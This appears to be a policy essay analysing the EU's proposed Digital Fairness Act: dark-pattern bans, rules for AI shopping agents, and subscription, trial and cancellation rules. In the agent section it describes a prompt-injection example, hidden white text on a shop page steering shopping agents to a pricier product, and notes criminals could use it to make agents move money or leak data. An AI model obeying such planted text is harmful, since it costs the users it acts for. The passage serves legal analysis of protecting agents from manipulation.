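The boundary with the DSA could still cause trouble. References to the UCPD in other laws would become references to the DFA, so Article 25 of the DSA would give way to the DFA. But the DFA gives way to the DSA where their rules overlap, so each law seems to defer to the other on a marketplace's pre-ticked box. The sensible reading is that the rules don't overlap, because Article 25 excludes whatever the DFA covers, and that Article 10 of the DFA therefore applies. Legislators could easily write this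 into the text. Otherwise, marketplaces could contest it in court.

It is also unclear whether the ban would cover deceptive tracking banners, because agreeing to tracking costs no money and a court might not regard it as economic behaviour. If manipulation is a separate ground under Article 10, a consumer authority could act against such a banner, alongside the data-protection authority, without showing an effect on economic behaviour. Article 10 is written for interfaces that deceive consumers, so it may not cover designs that mislead a software agent shopping for someone.

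### The rule against circumvention

Many duties in Chapter III would require traders to give people a button, a label or a switch. The obvious way traders could make these useless is through interface design. For example, an app could put the required autoplay switch seven menus deep, or turn autoplay back on after each update.

Article 29, the rule against undermining the chapter, would cover both tricks. The summary of the rule that accompanies the commentary by Sibony and colleagues doesn't mention intent. If the final text doesn't either, an authority could act against the buried switch without proving that the company hid it on purpose.

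Experience with consent banners shows why such a rule is needed. The GDPR gave people a right to refuse, and many websites responded with banners that made refusing tedious. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 banners on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. It also reported a small experiment with 40 people, in which removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

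Article 29 overlaps with the general ban, since deliberately hiding a switch would often count as manipulation too. It is still useful when manipulation is hard to show. For example, an app might display the switch clearly but turn off subtitles along with autoplay. The company deceives nobody, but it penalizes people for using the switch, which undermines the duty to provide it.

### Who could lengthen the list?

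Until now, only Parliament and the Council have been able to change the UCPD's blacklist, by passing a new law. This takes much longer than redesigning a checkout page, which a company can do in an afternoon. The Commission proposed one set of amendments to the directive in April 2018, and the rules applied from May 2022.

Article 10(3) would let the Commission add designs to Part III, or modify those already there, by delegated act. Parliament or the Council can usually block such an act by objecting within a few months, but neither has to vote for it. The DFA contains a similar power over addictive features.

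The legal difficulty is that Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the legislature to delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts the usual dispute over which elements are essential. In a 2012 case about surveillance of the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that elements are essential if they require political choices that belong to the legislature.

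The Commission can argue that Parliament and the Council would already have made the political choice in Article 10(1) by deciding that manipulative interfaces are unlawful, and that it would merely be identifying examples. The counterargument is that blacklisting a design changes the law for traders who use it, because they can no longer defend it by showing that it is unlikely to mislead or manipulate anyone.

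The Commission's argument is stronger if it can list only designs that already breach the general ban in nearly all cases. Fake low-stock claims would easily meet that test, but countdown timers as a whole would not, because some are truthful. Banning them all does look like a decision for the legislature. The power to "modify" existing entries should have the same limit, because a small change of wording could turn a ban on daily pop-ups into a ban on monthly ones.

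Under the proposal, the Commission could use a delegated act to ban a new trick on a website, but not an equivalent trick with handwritten price signs, even if traders at street markets all began using it. Sibony and colleagues want this power to cover the whole blacklist, so they would move it from the articles on interfaces and addictive design to Article 5.

The wider power is sensible consumer policy, but it would make the constitutional problem worse. Part III has a single subject, and the Commission can use the ban in Article 10(1) to decide what belongs on it. The older blacklist ranges from pyramid schemes to false claims that a product cures illness. Only the general unfairness test covers all of it, and that test gives the Commission far more room for political choices. Parliament and the Council could reduce the risk by setting criteria, such as evidence that a practice misleads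 people in nearly all circumstances. Without criteria, the narrower power in the proposal is safer.

### Is the general ban too vague?

Traders may still be unsure what "manipulate" means, because every shop tries to influence its customers. A shop puts the expensive wine at eye level, and its website makes the "buy" button larger than the one for saving an item for later. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) pointed out during the public consultation that EU law had no official definition of dark patterns beyond online platforms. The DFA's wording, borrowed from Article 25 of the DSA, doesn't help much. Courts have had few opportunities to explain it because Article 25 leaves so many cases to other laws.

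A new page design that raises sales by 15% may have tricked people, or it may have made the product easier to find, so sales figures alone cannot show whether a design is manipulative. A better test is whether people get what they wanted, which is roughly what the Commission's 2022 experiment measured. An authority could look at how many buyers cancel straight away or say afterwards that they never meant to order an extra such as insurance. Companies already have most of this information. Like the academics who would reverse the burden of proof, BEUC (2026) wants businesses to prove compliance once consumers have signalled possible misconduct. This would be particularly useful under the general ban.

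The alternative to a broad standard is a longer list of specific rules, which would also burden traders. A law that prescribed the size and colour of every button would be clear but soon out of date. EFF asks for explicit prohibitions without design mandates. Article 10 largely does this, since it forbids certain results and leaves the interface design to the trader. Traders have also been subject to broad tests since 2005, and the words "unfair" and "aggressive" in those tests are hardly more precise than "manipulate". National courts and authorities have used the tests successfully against some dark patterns.

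The objection is therefore a weak reason to drop the general ban, but a stronger complaint about timing. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers the 12-month deadline short for a law that requires interface redesign across consumer-facing websites and apps. A retailer can remove fake stock warnings in a week, but deciding whether a truthful but insistent discount banner is manipulative takes longer, and the first court judgments would arrive well after the deadline. Guidance with worked examples, published before the rules apply, would help most with borderline cases, such as a large red countdown clock that is accurate.

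## What rights would people have when an AI agent shops for them?

EU consumer law assumes that a person makes the purchase. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) describes this assumption as so obvious that lawmakers often do not state it. The assumption no longer holds for AI shopping agents, which are programs that search, choose or buy on a consumer's behalf. Articles 26 and 27 of the DFA would be the first EU rules written for contracts that such programs conclude.

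### How an agent buys something

An AI agent can order shoes as well as recommend them as a chatbot can. Suppose a user types "running shoes, size 42, under €100". The agent turns the request into search criteria and may fill in gaps from past orders, emails or a calendar, if it has access to them. It looks for matching shoes, using reviews, forums and product tests as well as the shops' own descriptions, then ranks the results and picks a pair. Depending on its settings, it either shows the user its choice or goes straight to checkout and submits the address and payment details.

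Some agents open a shop's ordinary website and click through it as a person would, so they encounter the stock notices, the tick boxes and the "buy" button. Others exchange data directly with the shop's computers through an application programming interface (API), a channel between programs. Busch names the Universal Commerce Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol as shared standards for this exchange. A purchase made this way involves no web page, so legal rules about what buttons must say are hard to apply to it.

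Comet, from the AI company Perplexity, is a browsing agent. Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction against it in the United States, but a federal appeals court vacated the injunction about three months before the Commission proposed the DFA. Other agents belong to a single marketplace or are built into a device's operating system.

Using AI for shopping advice is already common. A McKinsey survey that Busch cites found that 46% of EU consumers use AI tools to discover products and 63% to compare offers. Letting the software buy is newer, but Morgan Stanley expects agents to handle 10% to 20% of online transactions by 2030.

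### What Article 26 would require

The DFA's term for an agent is "automated system", which Article 3 defines as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including concluding contracts, without human intervention. The definition depends on what the software can do, so an agent is covered even if its user approves every purchase, as Dolejš notes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article in the Czech trade press.

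The software does not have to be AI either. The definition is separate from the one in the EU's AI Act, and according to Dolejš, the law firm Bristows thinks it could cover simple tools that follow fixed rules. A printer that orders ink whenever the cartridge runs low might qualify.

Most of the duties in Article 26 would fall on the trader that offers the system to consumers, called the provider here. This could be a technology company whose agent buys from many shops, or a retailer with its own shopping assistant. The provider would have to give users clear, accessible tools for setting the agent's limits. On first use, each user would have to choose one of three settings:

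- The agent asks for confirmation of every contract.
- The agent asks only about certain contracts, according to criteria the user sets, such as a maximum price.
- The agent never asks.

The provider would have to confirm the choice on a durable medium, such as an email, and let the user change it at any time. Whenever the agent asks for confirmation, it would first have to show key information, including the price and the seller's identity.

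Since users must choose for themselves, a provider could not supply an agent with full autonomy switched on by default. It could still try to steer them, say with a large green button for "Handle everything" and a small grey one for "Ask me each time". The general ban on manipulative interfaces and the rule against circumvention should both cover such designs.

One rule, Article 26(4)(b), would override the user's choice. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and obtain the user's confirmation. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, calls this the sharpest clause in the agent rules. For an €89 pair of shoes, the result would be as follows:

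| The user's setting | Provider has no stake in the sale | Provider earns a commission from the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask every time | The agent asks | The agent discloses the commission and asks |
| Ask only above €100 | The agent buys | The agent discloses the commission and asks |
| Never ask | The agent buys | The agent discloses the commission and asks |

Article 26 would place its duties on those who offer agents, so a shop that sells to somebody else's agent would have no duties as a provider and would not be required by the article to let agents use its site. The shop would still have to follow the rules for every online seller, including the blacklist and the Consumer Rights Directive.

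Article 27 would ease sellers' information duties where both sides of a transaction are automated. Its effect depends on what counts as automation on the seller's side. Nearly every online shop accepts orders without a human, so if that is enough, the article would cover most purchases by agents. It would cover far fewer if the shop also had to use an agent of its own.

Article 26 does not cover financial services. Its rules would apply to an agent that switches its user's electricity supplier but not to one that switches their car insurance, even though a bad insurance policy can do much more damage than a bad electricity tariff.

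### When the shop pays the agent's provider

William Fry's lawyers compare Article 26(4)(b) to the duty of loyalty, which requires a human agent to put the client first. They point out in Legal 500 that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to ask the user each time it proposed a contract that earned its provider money. That gives providers a commercial reason to avoid commissions, because frequent interruptions make the agent a worse product.

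The drawback is that people may stop reading the interruptions, as they did with cookie banners. A user who sees "we may earn a commission" before every purchase will probably learn to approve without looking. That is less likely here than with cookie banners, because the agent would ask only when it was about to spend the user's money, and the request would include a price and a seller's name, which people care about more than tracking. Still, if a free agent asked constantly and a paid one didn't, people who couldn't afford the subscription would get the worse service.

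Disclosing a commission also doesn't show users whether it affected the ranking. A user might learn that the provider earns €4 on a pair of €89 shoes, but not whether an equally good pair at €79 was ranked lower because its seller pays nothing. Busch points out that consumers typically can't see how an agent makes its decisions, so self-serving choices are hard to detect. To detect them, an authority would need the provider's records or would have to run the same request many times with and without paying sellers.

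Retailers' own assistants raise a different problem. A supermarket that offers an assistant has an interest in selling its own washing powder. If this counts as a conflict of interest, the supermarket could never offer the "never ask" setting, even to a customer who wants the same washing powder every month. That would be strange, because customers don't expect a supermarket's assistant to shop elsewhere and so don't rely on it for a neutral choice of seller. The recitals give sponsored suggestions and a preference for a merchant's products as examples of conflicts. The rule should probably cover an assistant that substitutes a more profitable brand, but not one that buys the washing powder the customer asked for. Parliament and the Council could say so in the text.

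US Senator Mark Warner has proposed a bill that would, at least in principle, require more loyalty from AI agents than the DFA would. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that he wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents and wants agents to operate like fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must by law act in someone else's interest. The DFA would let a provider keep a conflict of interest if it discloses the conflict and the user agrees to the purchase. A full fiduciary duty could also cover an agent that earns no commission but carelessly picks a poor deal. It would be harder to enforce, because a court would have to decide what a loyal agent would have bought, which is more difficult than checking whether an agent stopped and asked the user.

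### A pair of running shoes

Suppose the agent finds shoes for €89 on a shop's website. The page shows a false notice that only two pairs are left, and the checkout has a pre-ticked box for damage insurance at €8. The user has told the agent to ask only about purchases above €100. The agent leaves the box ticked and, because the total is €97, pays without asking.

The false notice is unlawful today even if no human saw it during this purchase. The UCPD's test is whether a claim is likely to affect the average consumer's decision, and the shop shows the same page to everyone. An authority can therefore act without establishing how the notice affected the agent. The user's claim is weaker, because if the agent would have chosen the same shoes anyway, the notice caused the user no loss. Under the DFA, the authority's case would be even simpler because, as Dolejš reports, the ten blacklisted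 designs include creating an impression of scarcity.

The user can also reclaim the €8 under the Consumer Rights Directive. It should make no difference whether a person or a program left the box ticked. Noticing the charge is harder. A careful person might wonder why €89 shoes cost €97, but an agent with a €100 limit can treat the total as a success. A price limit therefore does little to protect people against the small charges that pre-ticked boxes add.

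Article 26 might not cover the insurance, since financial services are excluded. Read literally, the exclusion could mean that an agent must ask its user before buying the shoes but not before buying the insurance. The ban on pre-ticked boxes would then be the user's main protection.

#### Is the user bound by the contract?

Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive requires consumers to "explicitly acknowledge" that an order obliges them to pay, typically by clicking a suitably labelled button. If the shop fails to arrange this, the consumer isn't bound by the order. Busch says it is unclear whether an agent can give the acknowledgement or a human still must.

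If only a human's click on the order button counts, a user could back out of any purchase that an agent made alone, even if the shop had labelled the button correctly and didn't know that software was clicking it. Courts would probably avoid this outcome by treating the agent's click as the user's, but that would be harder for a purchase through an API, which has no button to click.

The DFA would strengthen the shop's position, because the "never ask" setting makes sense only if an agent can bind its user without a human click. William Fry's lawyers see the same premise in the American appeal ruling on Comet, which held, on the record before the court, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. The parallel is suggestive but limited, because that case concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against unauthorised computer access, and not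 whether anyone had to pay. It would be safer to state in the Consumer Rights Directive that an agent may give the acknowledgement within the limits its user has set than to leave courts to infer it.

#### Who received the required information?

Before a sale, the shop must give the consumer information such as the total price, the seller's identity and the right to withdraw. In this purchase, the shop put all of that information on the page, but only the agent processed it. Current law doesn't settle whether that counts as informing the consumer.

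Article 26 would work sensibly with confirmation switched on, because the agent would have to pass the key facts on to the user. But the user with the €100 limit would get no information from the agent before the purchase. Their first chance to spot the insurance would be the order confirmation, which the shop must already send. Oddly, this user would be better off if the provider earned a commission on the shoes, because the agent would then have to stop and show the price, and the user might see that it was €8 too high.

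Busch suggests that shops give agents more information, in a machine-readable form. Long lists of mandatory disclosures overwhelm people, but software can easily process them and pick out the few items that matter to its user. Article 27 appears to take the opposite approach by easing duties when machines deal with each other. The two approaches could be compatible if the eased duties concern layout and prominence, which don't help software. They conflict if the shop may leave out facts the agent could have used, such as the cost of returning the shoes.

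#### Can the user send the shoes back?

People would keep their consumer rights when an AI agent shops for them, under both present law and the DFA. A consumer who buys goods online normally has 14 days from delivery to withdraw without giving a reason, and any insurance contract tied to the goods should end if they do. According to Legal 500, the DFA's recitals state that using an agent does not waive consumer rights, even if the agent is fully autonomous.

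EU law recently introduced a button for withdrawing from online contracts, but a user whose agent bought through an API may never visit the page that has it. Busch suggests requiring an equivalent for software, a "withdrawal API", so that the user could tell the agent to return the shoes.

If an agent buys the wrong shoes, the user can usually withdraw from the purchase, losing only some time and perhaps the return postage. But the right to withdraw doesn't cover flights, or hotel rooms and concert tickets for a specific date. If an agent books a non-refundable room for the wrong weekend, somebody has to bear the loss.

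#### Who answers for the agent's mistake?

The shop would be responsible for its false notice and its pre-ticked box. Responsibility is harder to assign for mistakes the shop had no part in. Busch finds little in EU consumer law on how to divide the loss between the user, the provider and the seller when an agent buys the wrong product, exceeds its budget or is deceived by a fraudster.

Suppose the agent ignores the €100 limit and orders a pair for €140. Under the DFA, the provider would have broken Article 26 by not asking the user, and any breach of Chapter III is unfair in itself. This connects the new rules to the existing remedies for unfair practices, according to the EU Internet Law &amp; Policy Blog. The email confirming the user's settings would be useful evidence. The provider's breach does not settle whether the shop can keep the €140. The shop could not have known about the limit,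 so it has a reasonable claim to rely on the order.

If the agent instead buys trail shoes for someone who runs on roads, Article 26 offers the user little help, because it governs when an agent must ask and what it must disclose, not how well it chooses. EU law on digital content covers defective digital services in general terms, so the user could argue that the agent is one, but would have to show that it performed worse than promised. The Product Liability Directive, which Busch also mentions, compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for money spent on the wrong shoes.

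Providers could reasonably object to paying for every disappointing purchase, since instructions are often vague and tastes differ. It would be fairer to hold them responsible when an agent breaches a limit the user explicitly set, at least where there is no right to withdraw. A date or a maximum price leaves little room for argument about what the user wanted.

### Can a shop manipulate software?

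Agents may protect people from some dark patterns. Busch presumes that they are immune to emotional advertising and to "confirm shaming", which means wording the button for refusing an offer to make people feel foolish. He also thinks they may resist nagging, countdown timers and scarcity notices better than people do. Dolejš reports that the DFA's blacklist includes presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and making a highlighted option look like the only one. Neither trick would obviously work on a program that can process every option on the page.

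Busch considers this benefit plausible but unproven. Research on whether language models reproduce human decision biases remains inconclusive, and he wants more experiments on how agents respond to manipulative pages. Agents may also help less than his list suggests. Urgent messages did not work on people in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments, so an agent that resists them may add little protection. Obstacles to refusing did work on people, and should matter little to software, which doesn't tire. But a badly worded question can mislead any buyer, human or software, that relies on the wording, and the pre-ticked box in the shoe example works on any buyer that leaves defaults alone.

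Agents also have weaknesses that people don't share. Changes to a picture that humans can't see can alter what software recognises in it. In a "prompt injection" attack, someone places text where an agent will process it and mistake it for an instruction. For example, a shoe shop could hide white text on a white background telling shopping agents that the €99 model is the only one that meets their user's needs. Criminals could use the same method to make an agent transfer money or reveal private data.

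It is uncertain whether Article 10 would prohibit the hidden line, because the general ban protects "consumers" and no consumer can see the line. The shop would argue that it has deceived only a program. An authority could answer that the user ended up with a more expensive pair of shoes, so the line distorted the user's economic behaviour as much as a direct trick would have. That argument fits the DFA's premise that an agent acts for the consumer. If the user has to pay for what the agent buys, a shop that manipulates the agent should be treated as having manipulated the user.

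The authority has the better argument, but the shop's is good enough to delay a case for years. Busch counted the lack of any provision protecting agents from manipulation among the most urgent gaps in the law, alongside the validity of contracts and the acknowledgement of payment. Adding "or automated systems acting on their behalf" after "consumers" in Article 10 would largely close the manipulation gap. Authorities would also need new methods, because an official who visits the shop's website will see nothing wrong. They would have to compare what the page shows people with what it supplies to software.

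A ban on hidden instructions would deter retailers more than fraudsters, who are already breaking the law when they empty bank accounts and won't be put off by a consumer regulation. A retailer with a brand and a bank account in the EU might be deterred, particularly if its competitors are hiding instructions too and it would prefer that nobody did.

### Where the agent rules came from

The agent rules owe a good deal to Christoph Busch. His *Consumer Law for AI Agents* (Busch, 2025), published in July 2025, a few days before the Commission's consultation opened, called for the DFA to cover agents explicitly. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) summarised his warning that an act written on the assumption that the buyer is human risked being outdated from the start. Busch mainly wanted to adapt existing rules so that they would work when a machine carries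 out the transaction. MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025) reported that he also saw a risk to business, because companies that build agents need to know whether the resulting contracts are valid.

Busch's July 2026 paper followed a workshop that the think tank CERRE (the Centre on Regulation in Europe) held in May with companies and policymakers. He sees two risks in leaving agents out of the DFA. Cautious companies might not offer agents in the EU, while less cautious ones would offer them anyway, and their users would have less protection than people who shop for themselves. Busch concedes that lawmakers could act too early, while the technology is still changing, but considers acting too late the greater danger. He points to online platforms, which the EU regulated only after the market had settled and change had become costly.

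The Commission adopted some of what Busch proposed. He had cited model rules from the European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, that require providers to disclose conflicts of interest. Article 26(4)(b) would also require providers to ask for the user's confirmation when they have such a conflict. Busch had suggested treating agents that need approval differently from those that act alone, and the DFA's three settings make that distinction. He also raised the possibility of mandatory "circuit-breakers", which would require human confirmation above a certain value or for certain kinds of product. Under the DFA, users could instead switch off confirmation whatever the price or product, unless the provider had a conflict of interest.

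The Commission's choice respects people's freedom to decide how much to delegate. For large purchases that the buyer cannot cancel, a confirmation step would still be worth having, even for users who have chosen "never ask". Confirming a €2,000 non-refundable holiday takes a few seconds, and few people who chose that setting while ordering dishwasher tablets will have had such a purchase in mind.

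Busch's most ambitious idea is "compliance by protocol". The law would require the shared standards through which agents and shops communicate to carry the mandatory information, the user's consent and a route for complaints. A shop that left out the return conditions could not complete the sale. Much of the law would then be enforced automatically, without checking thousands of shops one by one, but a mistake in the standard would affect every shop that uses it. Busch would wait until it is clearer which standards will prevail, and that seems right.

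He favours the resulting agent rules. Dolejš quotes him as calling them the most innovative part of the proposal and saying that their disclosure duty should stop agents from becoming "double agents". He is not a detached judge, since the Commission's impact assessment cites his work and he sits on two of its expert groups. The CERRE series that published his paper also had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although CERRE states that its authors work independently. These links don't make his arguments wrong, but they do mean that the 2025 papers, the CERRE paper and the impact assessment are not independent support for the same rules.

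### Should the law single out agents?

On the day the proposal appeared, Sibony and colleagues said they would look more closely at whether it respects technological neutrality and whether it offers a high level of protection in relation to AI agents. Technological neutrality is the principle that a law should regulate what people do, whatever tools they use. Neutral rules tend to stay applicable for longer. For example, the UCPD's ban on misleading claims predates the smartphone but applies to apps unchanged.

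Article 26 only partly meets this standard. Its definition covers any software that can conclude contracts, whether or not it uses AI, so it should survive changes in the technology. The duties are less neutral. A comparison website that earns commissions must explain how it ranks its results but does not have to stop the customer and ask for confirmation, whereas an agent earning the same commissions would have to.

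The rule can reasonably treat autonomous agents differently from comparison websites because the buyer's role is different. A comparison website may earn a commission, but the customer still sees a list and chooses from it. With an autonomous agent, the customer makes no such choice before the purchase unless the law requires one.

The neutrality argument works better against the rules that remain tied to screens. Busch argues that lawmakers should define the aim of a rule, such as informed consent to a payment, and let traders decide how to achieve it. Required wording on a button doesn't help a buyer whose agent never encounters the button. If shops had to obtain the buyer's consent in a form they could later prove, the rule would work for both a person at a checkout and an agent using an API, and lawmakers would not have to rewrite it for the next method of buying.

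## What would change for subscriptions, free trials and cancellation?

A subscription trap keeps charging people for something they never meant to subscribe to or no longer want. Often a free trial turns into a paid contract because the customer forgot to cancel it, or a one-year contract silently renews for another year. Some customers remember in time but struggle to cancel because they have to phone during office hours, even though they signed up with two taps. The European Consumer Centres, which help people with cross-border complaints, still receive many complaints about these traps, according to *ECC-Net's Perspective on the Digital Fairness Act*. Cheap introductory offers, like free trials, commonly lead people into them.

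Under Article 20 of the DFA, a trader would have to remind the customer before a free trial ends and get their active acceptance of the paid contract (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription*). Later articles cover renewal reminders and ways to end a contract. The Next Web describes the cancellation rule as a termination button on every online subscription, which would let people cancel in a few clicks.

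Automatic renewal would remain lawful. *EU plant Digital Fairness Act* (Bergmann, 2026) describes a duty to notify customers before each renewal, and a customer who ignored the notice would still have to pay. Some coverage instead suggests a ban. *EU will digitalen Verbraucherschutz stärken*, by the German media news service epd medien (2026), lists one on unwanted automatic renewals.

A customer's silence would therefore end a free trial but continue a paid subscription. This difference makes sense because someone who has paid for a year knows what the service costs and may depend on it. If cloud storage lapsed whenever a customer missed an email, people could lose their photographs. Someone on a free trial has less to lose and has not yet paid for the service.

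A renewal notice is of little use if it arrives ten months before the charge, or only an hour before. Neither Nordqvist nor Bergmann says when the DFA would require traders to send one. French law requires traders to notify customers between three months and one month before the deadline for refusing renewal.

### One subscriber, from trial to cancellation

Suppose Inês signs up on 1 March for a service that streams cooking videos. The first 30 days are free, and a year then costs €96. She enters her card details at the start.

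| Step | EU law today | Under the DFA package |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March: she signs up | The service must give the price, the duration, the renewal terms and the conditions for cancelling | These duties would broadly remain |
| 15 March: the withdrawal period ends | She can withdraw until then, unless she has validly given up the right | The right would remain, with clearer rules for digital media |
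| 31 March: the first charge | The service can charge her without asking again, if it explained the terms at sign-up | The service would first have to remind her and obtain her acceptance |
| A year later: renewal | No general EU rule requires a reminder | The service would have to remind her |
| She decides to leave | Cancelling must not be unreasonably difficult, but no EU rule requires a button | She could cancel online in a few clicks |

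Today, Inês loses her right to withdraw 16 days before she pays anything. The Court of Justice accepted this kind of outcome in a 2023 case about the learning platform Sofatutor. It held that a customer who signs up for a free trial has only one right of withdrawal, at the start, as long as the trader clearly explains then that the customer will have to pay later. Otherwise, the customer gets another 14 days when the paid period begins.

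The current rules therefore protect people who were never told the price, but not people who were told and forgot. Article 20 would protect both. If Inês ignored the reminder in March, she would owe nothing. Charging her anyway would be unfair in itself, like any other breach of Chapter III.

Traders will look for ways to get consent early. The service might ask Inês to tick a box when she signs up on 1 March, agreeing to pay on the 31st, or send the reminder an hour after she signs up. Bergmann describes the reminder as coming before the consent, which should rule out the box at sign-up. The early reminder seems to fall under Article 29, which prohibits undermining the chapter.

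Cheap trials may be a bigger problem. If Article 20 applies only to free trials, the service could avoid the rule by charging €1 for the first month. The European Consumer Centres often see low-cost offers used as bait, so the rule should cover any introductory price that later rises sharply.

### Cancelling and withdrawing

A customer can withdraw from an online subscription within 14 days of concluding the contract. Withdrawal undoes the contract, so the customer can get the money back, less a proportionate amount for any service they asked to start straight away. Cancellation ends the contract only for the future, and it may not take effect until the end of the agreed period.

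A termination button makes cancelling easier, but it doesn't by itself create a right to end a contract early. If Inês accepted the paid year and pressed the button in May, she would normally keep access until the following March, when the subscription would end instead of renewing, and she wouldn't get a refund.

Since 19 June 2026, traders who sell through a website or an app have had to provide a withdrawal button wherever the customer has a right to withdraw. The button must be easy to find and available throughout the withdrawal period. The customer identifies the contract and confirms the withdrawal. The trader must then acknowledge the withdrawal and state its date and time, which helps the customer prove that they met the deadline.

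EU law requires companies to give customers a clearly labelled way to withdraw from a contract for two weeks. The law firm Freshfields notes in its series on the Fitness Check that EU law has no equivalent for ordinary cancellation. The DFA's termination button would close that gap.

### The special case of streaming and news

Customers generally have 14 days to withdraw from a digital subscription, but they can waive this right for digital content before they sign up. Such waivers are common in streaming and gaming, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. The company must get the customer's express consent to immediate supply and their acknowledgement that this ends the right to withdraw. Many people give both with a single tick because they want to start watching.

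The waiver is available for "digital content" but not for "digital services", and the boundary is hard to draw. A downloaded film is content, and online storage is a service. A streaming subscription includes films, but also recommendations, profiles and a catalogue that changes every week. A recital in a 2019 directive favours the service rules in cases of doubt.

The classification matters a great deal to both sides. Suppose a customer pays €96 for a year without a trial, watches an entire series over five days and then withdraws. Under the service rules, they would owe about €1.30, in proportion to the time they used. Under the content rules, they would get no refund if they had validly waived their right of withdrawal. The same applies to newspapers when someone subscribes to read one investigation.

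The simplification directive that accompanies the DFA is meant to settle how people can end digital media subscriptions during the 14-day withdrawal period. In its highlights, which EUbusiness reproduces, the Commission promises "clearer rules" but does not say whether customers would keep the right to withdraw after they start watching or reading. Keeping that right would require streaming companies and publishers to calculate partial refunds and accept that some customers will watch or read a lot and then cancel. If customers could still waive it, companies would keep the money, but the right would mean little. The Commission says its amendments to the Consumer Rights Directive should reduce burdens on traders while maintaining consumer protection, so it is unlikely to abolish the right outright.

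A fair compromise would charge customers for what they consume. Watching a whole series uses more than five days' worth of a year's subscription, but a customer who played one trailer should not lose €96.

The UK is addressing the same question in subscription rules due to take effect in January 2027. According to Subscription Compass' *Digital subscriptions and apps*, draft regulations would end the initial cooling-off right for customers who buy only digital content once supply begins, provided they had first given express consent and an acknowledgement. For free trials, UK law relies on reminders and a second cooling-off period when payment starts. Customers who forget to cancel have to notice the charge and ask for a refund, whereas under the DFA they would not be charged.

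### How many people are caught?

So many people use subscriptions that even a low rate of traps affects millions. Freshfields reports that 51% of participants in the Fitness Check's consumer survey had bought, used, renewed or cancelled a digital subscription in the previous year, and 33% had started a free trial. The subscription economy has tripled since 2017, according to Inside Privacy, also citing the Fitness Check. These figures don't measure how many people paid for something they didn't want.

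The British government estimated that people in the UK had nearly 10 million unwanted subscriptions and spent £1.6 billion a year on them. Scaled up to the EU's population, that would be roughly €12 billion a year, well above the Commission's minimum estimate of €7.9 billion for all harmful online practices. The two estimates must be measuring different things, since the British one includes subscriptions that people neglected to cancel but weren't necessarily trapped in.

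Sellers still profit from customers' inattention. In *Selling Subscriptions*, the economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney studied American payment-card data for ten popular services. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the subscription stops unless the customer enters the new number, so even inattentive people have to decide whether to continue. Cancellations jumped when cards were replaced. They estimated that inattention raised the sellers' revenues by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service.

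This is good evidence that many people pay for subscriptions they would cancel if asked whether they wanted to keep them. It also suggests that the DFA's rule on trials, which requires people to decide, would do more than its rule on renewals, which only requires a message that people may not open.

### What the national cancellation buttons have achieved

Germany has required a cancellation button since July 2022. A company that sells continuing contracts on its website must provide a button labelled "cancel contracts here" or something equally clear. The button must lead to a page where the customer confirms the cancellation. If the button is missing or defective, the customer can end the contract at any time without notice. France introduced a similar online procedure in 2023, often called cancellation "in three clicks". ECC-Net cites both laws and asks for an EU rule that lets people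 cancel in two or three clicks.

Compliance in Germany was poor at first. Consumer organisations checked several hundred websites in the law's early months and sent well over a hundred formal warnings to companies whose cancellation buttons were missing, hidden or badly labelled. German courts have also objected to sites that made customers log in before they could cancel, which is an obstacle for someone who has forgotten the password to a service they no longer use.

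These checks measure whether companies obeyed the law, and are weaker evidence of whether people now waste less money. Comparing cancellations before and after July 2022 would help, but Germany also limited automatic renewals that year. Under new contracts, a subscription that continues after its first term must let the customer leave with a month's notice. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of the button from that of the shorter commitment.

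The second German reform may matter more than the button. A button is of limited use to someone whose contract has just renewed for twelve months, whereas the German rule means that customer pays for one more month at most. A reminder under the DFA would help people avoid such a renewal, but the German rule would better protect anyone who missed the reminder. The German button also has an unusually effective sanction, because a company that hides it loses the right to hold customers to their contracts. If an EU-wide button replaced the national ones, it would be worth keeping that sanction.

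### The objections from publishers and technology companies

German press publishers criticized the proposal on the day it appeared. Their associations BDZV and MVFP told epd medien that it was a "dangerous restriction" of the digital press's business models. They objected to new information duties and to bans on successful subscription designs, and accused the Commission of caring little about a free and independent press.

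Newspapers' financial worry is reasonable, since they rely on cheap or free trials to find subscribers, and some readers who fail to confirm would have been happy to stay. But part of the revenue at stake comes from readers who forgot to cancel. It isn't fair to charge people who aren't reading, even to fund a good cause like journalism.

Publishers may also lose less than they fear. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain compared trials that renewed automatically with trials that ended by themselves, in an experiment on more than two million readers of a European newspaper. Roughly a quarter to a third of the readers who would have taken a trial that ended by itself turned down one that renewed, apparently because they expected to forget to cancel. Automatic renewal still brought in more paying subscribers just after the trial, but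 its advantage shrank over time. A publisher that depends on immediate revenue would notice the loss, and small newspapers are probably the least able to wait for the gains.

Technology companies again point to weak enforcement. Bitkom, a German digital association, told epd medien that the EU should apply existing rules more consistently, particularly to sellers from outside the EU. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) had earlier made much the same argument.

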